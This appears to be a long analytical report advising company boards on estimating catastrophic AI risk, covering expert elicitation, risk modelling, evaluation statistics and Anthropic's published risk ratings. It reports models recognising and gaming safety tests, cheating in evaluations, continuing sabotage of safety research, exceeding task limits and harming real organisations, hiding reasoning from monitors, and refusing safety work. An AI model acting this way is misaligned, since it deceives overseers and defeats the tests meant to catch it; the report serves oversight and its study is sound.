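Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The arithmetic mean, which adds the figures and divides by two, is about 5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is 1%. A board that tolerates an annual risk of up to 2% would reject a proposal if it used the arithmetic mean and accept it if it used the geometric mean.

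The right way to average experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of two experts has the right picture of the world, the other has the wrong one, and nobody can tell which. If one of them puts the risk at 10%, for example, a 50% chance that they are right makes the combined risk at least 5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts understand the problem the same way and their answers are noisy estimates of one underlying number. Disagreements about AI catastrophe look more like the first kind, because people disagree about how the danger works, so the arithmetic mean is usually the better default.

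The highest answers dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the geometric mean is 0.16%, but the arithmetic mean is about 1.1%, eleven times what it would be if all ten had said 0.1%. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one overconfident optimist can make it almost as low as they like. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. If the first expert says one in a million instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.03%.

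### A panel of 272 experts

The largest recent exercise of this kind on AI is a three-round Delphi study from late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk over the next five years. The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes companies and governments keep their current practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards. The other assumes they adopt pragmatic safeguards.

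Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%, and put competition between developers or states at 16.6%. With the extra safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

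These figures sound worse than Christiano's, but they use a much wider definition of catastrophe. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The first two thresholds differ greatly in value. American agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so preventing a million deaths would be worth over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the thresholds might not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm. They also cautioned that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

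The wider definition can also make estimates seem to agree when they measure different things. At a constant rate, 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year, very close to Christiano's 4%. A board paper that put them side by side would seem to show a panel and a director reaching the same answer. But the panel's figure includes a costly economic disruption, while Christiano's refers to permanently losing control of AI.

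Directors also cannot add up the 24 figures, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. With the extra safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as about 10% if the risks always occurred together, but it would be at least 78% if they were independent.

The panel's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and is easily mistaken for the spread of individual opinions, which is much wider. For example, if 100 experts had answered that question, an interval of this width, calculated in the usual way, would imply that their answers had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, more than the estimate itself.

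Many of the panellists also co-wrote the paper, and some may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. Their answers were anonymous, which removes some of the pressure to conform but doesn't help if the panel overrepresents people who already worry about these risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues reported that it had no influence on the analysis. The study is better for comparing risks than for setting a company's risk estimate, since a panel that overestimates every risk could still rank them correctly.

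### Multiplying uncertain steps

Experts may find it easier to judge the steps toward a catastrophe than the whole event. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out a six-step method for estimating risk this way. Most of them work at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They choose representative scenarios and break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. They first estimate these factors without AI, then pick measurable indicators, such as test scores. Experts judge how a given score would change each factor, and the team combines the results.

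In an example with invented numbers, 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, for a total of 1,000. If the three stages of an attack succeed 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, 1% of attacks get through. At $5 million each, those ten successful attacks cause $50 million in damage a year. If a new model raises the success rate of the hardest stage from 10% to 30%, the annual damage triples to $150 million. If it instead raises the easiest stage from 50% to 60%, the damage rises by only a fifth. Directors can see which test result matters most from a calculation like this, but not from a rating such as "low".

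Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate a most likely value and a range for each factor. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of outcomes. Murray and colleagues have tried the method mostly on cyberattacks, where some damage figures exist. They think it could also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they acknowledge that any such model is hard to validate because data on harm from AI is scarce.

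The simulation also has to allow for dependence between the factors. Suppose a catastrophe needs four things to happen, and experts give each a probability of 0.1, with a 90% range from 0.032 to 0.32, which is half a power of ten each way. Multiplying the four central values gives 1 in 10,000. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the final range extends one power of ten each way (0.5 × √4), from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

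If the errors are fully correlated, they are all in the same direction and add up. The range then extends two powers of ten each way (0.5 × 4), from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. This could happen if all four estimates depend on how capable the next model is, or if the same optimistic person supplied them.

Correlated errors also raise the risk itself. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the median of the possible values, but the average matters more for a decision because it weights the bad cases by their size. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a log scale and no probability exceeds 100%, the average is about 1 in 3,800 with independent errors and about 1 in 250 with fully correlated ones. Management could report "1 in 10,000" in both cases, although the average risk is 15 times higher in the second.

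Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Experts must then answer many more questions. For an event with three yes-or-no causes, they must estimate eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, instead of the single probability that a simpler model needs.

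### Missing scenarios and scarce experts

No elicitation procedure can put a probability on an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one team keep writing detailed scenarios, so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each scenario.

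Carpenter and colleagues model their process on an American programme for terrorism insurance. The programme described an imaginary car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. This detail lets an underwriter check which buildings and workers the company insures. But people often find a vivid, specific story more likely than a vague one, even though adding details can't make it more likely. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the team writing the scenarios should stay independent of the team estimating their probabilities. At an AI company, this would mean that whoever writes a threat model doesn't also decide how probable it is. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test the process on real AI risks.

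Companies also have trouble finding qualified people to ask, because very few understand both advanced AI and, for example, how terrorist groups obtain pathogens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method, although the EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods. The paper lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists among the obstacles to using Bayesian networks.

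The field is small, and its studies share authors. Four of the eleven people who wrote the workshop paper also co-wrote the Delphi study, and one of them, Malcolm Murray, is the first author of SaferAI's method. A board that hears of all three is therefore hearing partly from the same people. If experts' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging n experts reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about two.

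Murray and colleagues are exploring language models as substitutes for scarce experts, after checking the models' answers against those of people. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but agreement with people shows only that a model can reproduce human judgements, including any errors that humans share. Copies of one model also make very similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, a thousand simulated experts would provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. If the company uses the model whose risk it is assessing, the estimate may also be too low, because a model that hides its abilities in tests could understate them here too.

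### What directors need to know about a number

A director can ask for six pieces of information about any probability that comes from expert judgement.

- Question wording. Directors need the exact text that the experts saw, with the event, the period and any conditions. It should state whether the company's safeguards are working in the scenario, since one expert may assume that they are while another ignores them.
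- Who answered. Employees know the most about unreleased models, but many own shares in the company. Rank can matter too: Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic, said that more senior staff there are generally more concerned, as Axios reported. A small internal survey, such as one Anthropic ran with 16 staff, could therefore give a different answer with a different mix of people.
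- Who declined. If 40 of 100 experts reply with an average of 10%, and the other 60 would have said 1%, the figure for the whole group is 4.6%. Specialists who think the question has no meaningful answer are especially likely to drop out, and their reasons belong in the paper.
- Pooling rule. The analyst should choose it before seeing the answers. Otherwise somebody who wants a low figure can try several averages and keep the lowest.
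- Spread. The board should get every individual answer, without names, because an average of 5% could come from a panel that agrees on 5% or from one split between 0.1% and 10%. In the split panel, finding out why the two sides disagree is worth more than polling more people.
- Dependence. Analysts should identify the premises that several estimates share, then recalculate the result with those estimates moving together. If the answer changes by a factor of ten, the shared premise deserves more of the board's time than any single estimate.

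## Tests of AI models as evidence of risk

Experts who estimate the risk from a particular model usually start from its test results, so a flaw in the tests can bias a whole panel's estimates in the same direction. Developers and outside evaluators run three main kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, assistance trials measure how much it helps people do something, and conduct tests measure how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. None of these tests measures the probability of a catastrophe. Turning a score into a probability requires further assumptions, which can affect the resulting estimate more than the score does.

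### From a score to a probability

A capability evaluation tests a model on a set of tasks, such as answering biology questions or breaking into a simulated network, and measures how many it completes. If the model fails at tasks an attacker would need done, staff conclude that it can't help an attacker much. If it succeeds, they still need estimates for the rest of the risk model, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack.

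Companies often stop before making those estimates and report only whether a model crosses a threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes tests run before their release, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic held this second view "with some uncertainty", but the card's executive summary does not quantify that uncertainty.

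An assistance trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares how often they succeed. An analyst can put the resulting ratio straight into a risk model. If attackers had a 0.5% chance of success each year (an invented figure) and AI multiplied it by 1.4, the chance would rise to 0.7%. The trial measures only the 1.4, so the 0.5% has to come from historical records or expert judgement. The analyst also has to assume that AI would help real attackers as much as it helped the volunteers.

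In a conduct test, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could deceive, cheat or sabotage, and record how often it does. They can multiply that rate by the number of similar situations in real use and by the share of failures that could cause serious harm. This calculation works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use, and that has become the hardest assumption to defend.

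### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance with hands-on biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

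Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore miss such an effect 64% of the time, whereas if the AI had no effect, it would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. The null result therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a factor of only about 1.5. A board paper could accurately say that the trial found no significant difference, but many directors would be more reassured by that than they should be.

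The partial results suggest somewhat more risk. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% at growing cells, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented example above, this range would put the annual chance between 0.37% and 1.3%.

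The pooled result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices many times more successful. It doesn't cover the people a board should worry about most, who might have training, colleagues and more than eight weeks. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have stopped some of them. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

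Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted these results badly. They expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, overestimating both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Expert judgement is rarely tested on questions this close to catastrophic risk.

### Capability elicitation in practice

A low score on a capability evaluation is reassuring only if the testers got close to the model's best performance. The number of attempts alone can reverse a finding. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will almost always record a failure, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra attempts help most when the attacker can easily tell which one worked, as when breaking into a computer, and less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

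The biology trial showed poor elicitation. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though the work relied heavily on visual judgment. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct genetic sequences. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which suggests that skill with the models mattered more than time spent using them. Hong and colleagues thought their study might underestimate what novices who were more skilled with the models could achieve.

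A board can ask for a graph of the score against the effort spent on elicitation, measured in attempts, computing cost or staff time, without needing to understand the tools. If the score was still rising when the team stopped, the final score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The paper should also state whether the testers had a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can look like inability in the totals.

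Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a monitor to look for cheating in its capability evaluations. In one case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and AISI found that the model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A model that passes a test by cheating hasn't demonstrated the skill being tested, though the cheating may itself be a dangerous skill. Someone has to read the transcripts to know which skill a score reflects.

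### Benchmarks that are too easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models. Once the best models complete nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and can't measure further improvement. If one model completes 97 of 100 tasks and its successor completes 99, the difference could easily be luck, and a model ten times as capable could complete only one more task. A director looking at a graph of the scores would see progress levelling off even if the models were still improving.

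For its December 2026 findings, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take up to about 40 minutes. A test with nothing harder than six-minute problems would have missed most of that improvement.

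Saturation matters most for tests meant to rule out a danger. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability being tested, so the test is useful as long as models fail it. Once models pass, the company cannot tell from the result whether a model only knows the textbook or could replace a specialist, and it must rely on harder tests or on judgement.

A near-perfect score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. The models in the biology trial helped novices only modestly, although they came from companies whose best systems already beat experts on several biology benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A board should therefore ask what the maximum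 score on each test would imply about the real world, and how far below the maximum the model scored.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

Conduct tests have a different statistical problem, because the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose a team runs a model 300 times in situations representative of its real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the team can put a 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the limit on annual risk below 1%.

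A 1% limit on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 failures over a million uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, and the test can't distinguish these cases. The team would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one failure per million uses.

Most of those 10,000 failures might do no harm, so an estimate of catastrophic risk also needs the share that could do catastrophic harm. Tests of ordinary behaviour provide little evidence about that share. A model that misbehaves mainly when the stakes are high could have a low overall failure rate even if it often fails in those situations.

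Three hundred runs may also provide much less information than 300 independent observations would. Evaluators often run a model many times in each of a few scenarios. If they run it 30 times in each of ten scenarios, and it always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is about 26%. Directors should ask for the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

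*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and reported no confirmed sabotage. However, two of the models frequently refused to do the safety work, and a run that ends in a refusal provides little evidence about how the model would have done it.

AISI later tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and got different results when it changed the scenario. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. AISI concluded that its results could not rule out that models will sometimes undermine safety work, partly because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the test.

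### Evaluation awareness and the word "representative"

The 1% limit holds only if the 300 runs are representative of real use. A pollster can learn about a million voters from a random thousand because being in the sample doesn't change how people vote. But if a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently, the runs measure only its failure rate in tests. They put no limit on its failure rate in real use, and running 3,000 more tests would only make the estimate of the test failure rate more precise.

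Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the runs as tests, only 30 of the 300 are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. If it recognises 96%, only 12 are informative and the limit is 22%. If it recognises all of them, the absence of failures is compatible with any failure rate.

The 96% comes from one of AISI's tests before release, where that was the share of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, as 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. But a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. The 22% limit is a worst case because it would apply only if every run in that 96% were worthless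 as evidence.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, made this distinction about the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal state, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, the card has little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Directors who received only the 43% would know that they should trust the audit less, without knowing which way to adjust the result.

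Experiments that vary what a model is told about a test can help estimate how much its behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A board that saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of almost five. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

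Test awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between their test and real behaviour.

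Some models act on a belief that nothing in a test is real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

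Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct of this kind as important evidence, even though management might want to dismiss it because the model "knew" it was in a test. The advice seems right, since a model that behaves badly because it believes a situation is fake could wrongly believe the same about a real job. Good conduct deserves more suspicion, because a model that recognised the test could have behaved well for that reason alone.

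Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort capability scores too. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned that this awareness could mask dangerous abilities. It can also inflate scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) described how the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted its answers. No standard correction will fix a score when the error could go in either direction.

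Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues built theirs so that none of the models could reliably tell the test transcripts from records of real use. That made their finding of no sabotage more convincing, but such tests can go out of date quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

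Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of a test is also becoming less reliable. GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute problems show that a model can do a lot of thinking without writing it down, and AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in real use. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

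Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use is probably the best check available, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. This comparison can reveal common differences, such as a model cutting corners more often for customers than for testers. It is little help with failures so rare or well hidden that nobody has recorded one in real use.

### Which version, with which safeguards

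Even a perfect test applies only to the system tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is available to approved organisations with fewer restrictions. The statement "we tested the new model" could therefore refer to either system.

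Tests without safeguards show what a model could do for someone who stole it or got past its filters, while residual risk for ordinary customers should be estimated from tests with safeguards on. A result from one setting can mislead when it is applied to the other. AISI ran the Mythos 5 test with the public product's safeguards off and internet access on, so the nine failures in 43 runs don't give a failure rate for Fable's customers. For the same reason, a test of Fable that found no failures wouldn't rule them out for a researcher using Mythos.

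Safeguards can also change a model's performance on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for the 5.1 models. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. When those safeguards block a request, a weaker fallback model can take over. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of attacks on the system ran on the fallback model, so a team that tested only the main model would have missed them all.

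The model tested may also differ from the one released. One of the four models in Souly and colleagues' study was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and developers may keep training a model after sending evaluators a copy. The board paper should identify the exact version tested for each result, list what changed before release, and state which tests the company repeated on the final product.

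### How developers misjudged their own speed

When benchmarks are no longer informative, companies can ask their staff how useful a model is. Anthropic has done this in a small survey, and its threshold for automated research depends partly on how much AI speeds up progress. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) recounts a randomised trial from 2025 in which METR tested the accuracy of such impressions. The trial involved 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

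The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. They overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If a company's engineers reported that AI had doubled their speed and were wrong by the same factor, their real gain in speed would be about a third.

This error would make AI look more powerful than it is, but staff may not always err in that direction. In the biology trial, both groups worked on the same tasks for eight weeks. Over that time, the people with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

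The 19% figure is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect, and METR considered the data unreliable. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) cautioned readers against posts that presented the 18% as an established gain.

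The experiment went wrong because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Withholding tasks can hide a real effect. If AI halves the time for 30% of equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, it saves 15% overall. But the experiment would measure no saving if programmers withheld all the tasks where AI helps. METR thought that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding programmers up, and by more than the raw results showed.

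So a board can't correct a staff survey by subtracting the error from 2025, but it can ask management to measure the speedup directly. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with better compliance. An AI company should find these easier to run than an outsider would, because it already assigns its engineers' work and pays for their time. Until the company has such data, any estimate that relies on how much faster staff feel should have a range that allows for an error of 1.5 times in either direction.

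## Published risk ratings and the assumptions that failed

Anthropic turns test results, staff surveys and arguments about its safeguards into short risk ratings. It published its rating for misalignment in October 2025 and again in February, April and August 2026. Its models became much more capable over those ten months, but the rating rose only one step, from "very low" to "low". Meanwhile, incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that both companies had relied on false assumptions.

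### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | Main models | Rating | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | First rating, published as a pilot |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | More capable model; first full Risk Report |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Large jump in ability; mistakes found in Anthropic's own processes |
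| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | Less certainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |

The pilot rating relied mainly on two judgements. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these judgements were enough, so they also analysed the most likely routes to harm one by one. They published in late October but described the risk as of the summer, and discussed newer models only briefly.

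In February, Anthropic kept almost the same words for Opus 4.6, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Unusually, it also gave a number, saying it was most concerned about sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. Anthropic did not supply the other two figures needed to calculate the added risk, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 10%, and the chance of the sabotage is 1%. A 50% increase would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%, so a 1% chance of that increase would add 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk.

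Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounted how the company explained this, by comparing the model to expert mountain guides, who are careful but lead their clients to more dangerous places. For example, if a model misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it three times as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does twice the damage, the risk triples.

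Anthropic also disclosed mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but it wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Directors could therefore ask, before the next release, whether the standard had improved. By late June Anthropic had already published a system card for that release, Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

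The February and April ratings don't cover the same risks. The February threat model included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, and the April one excluded "honest mistakes". Anthropic also cut the list of routes to harm from eight to six, because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. The April report counted "significantly harmful" outcomes, where the February report had counted catastrophic ones. The first two changes make a low rating easier to reach and the third makes it harder, so nobody can tell from the two ratings how much the risk rose.

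Anthropic said the uncertainty behind the August move to "low" came from "recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test of Mythos 5, in which the model had affected real organisations, and it did not publish its assessment of them until October. Anthropic had also given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft report. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Directors would want to hear from both sides, because they would learn more from the disagreement than from either rating.

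### The formula behind the August rating

The August Risk Report defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models, after safeguards. Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

Total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberately engineered risk

Covered risk comes through any of eight routes Anthropic lists, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help later models, and undermining decisions in major governments. Uncovered risk comes through any other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately put into the model.

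Anthropic then divides covered risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind that staff have reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means it would appear across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each type has its own term:

Risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

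Anthropic fills in these terms with words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz pointed out that these equations are true by definition. They still help readers see which claim supports which term. But the ratings are words, so readers have to assign numbers to them before multiplying. In the row for pervasive misalignment, one director might read "very low" as 1% and "somewhat low" as 20%, which gives 0.2%. Another might read them as 5% and 45%, which gives 2.25%, more than eleven times as much.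 Neither could finish the calculation, because the harm has no rating.

Directors can check whether verbal risk ratings are consistent without knowing anything about machine learning. The total risk can't be lower than the risk from any one part. Anthropic rated the engineered part "low", so Mowshowitz argued that the total could not be "very low", although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported that rating. Both can be right only if Anthropic's "very low" referred to the covered part alone, and a board could ask whether it did.

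The report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to monitor and test them. The formula has no separate term for this claim, though Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs. The company also listed among the report's limitations the possibility that models are better at concealment than it believes.

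Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if the key assumption is true and 5% if it is false, and that staff think there is a 10% chance that it is false. The overall risk is then 0.59%, and about 85% of that comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. If the chance that it is false is 30%, the overall risk rises to 1.57%. Both 10% and 30% are reasonable readings of "unlikely", so a board could learn more by asking for this one probability than by going through the rest of the table.

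The claim that safeguards would usually prevent harm also depends on detection. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts to cause harm, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If staff have a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20 independent attempts. But if a single attempt is enough to cause harm, their chance is only 10%. The attempts also aren't independent if the model can tell where the monitors are. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some gaps in the company's monitoring, though Anthropic's models didn't mention the main weaknesses when staff asked them to guess.

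### How readers interpret probability words

People can agree on a verbal rating of probability while meaning different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the sentence what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

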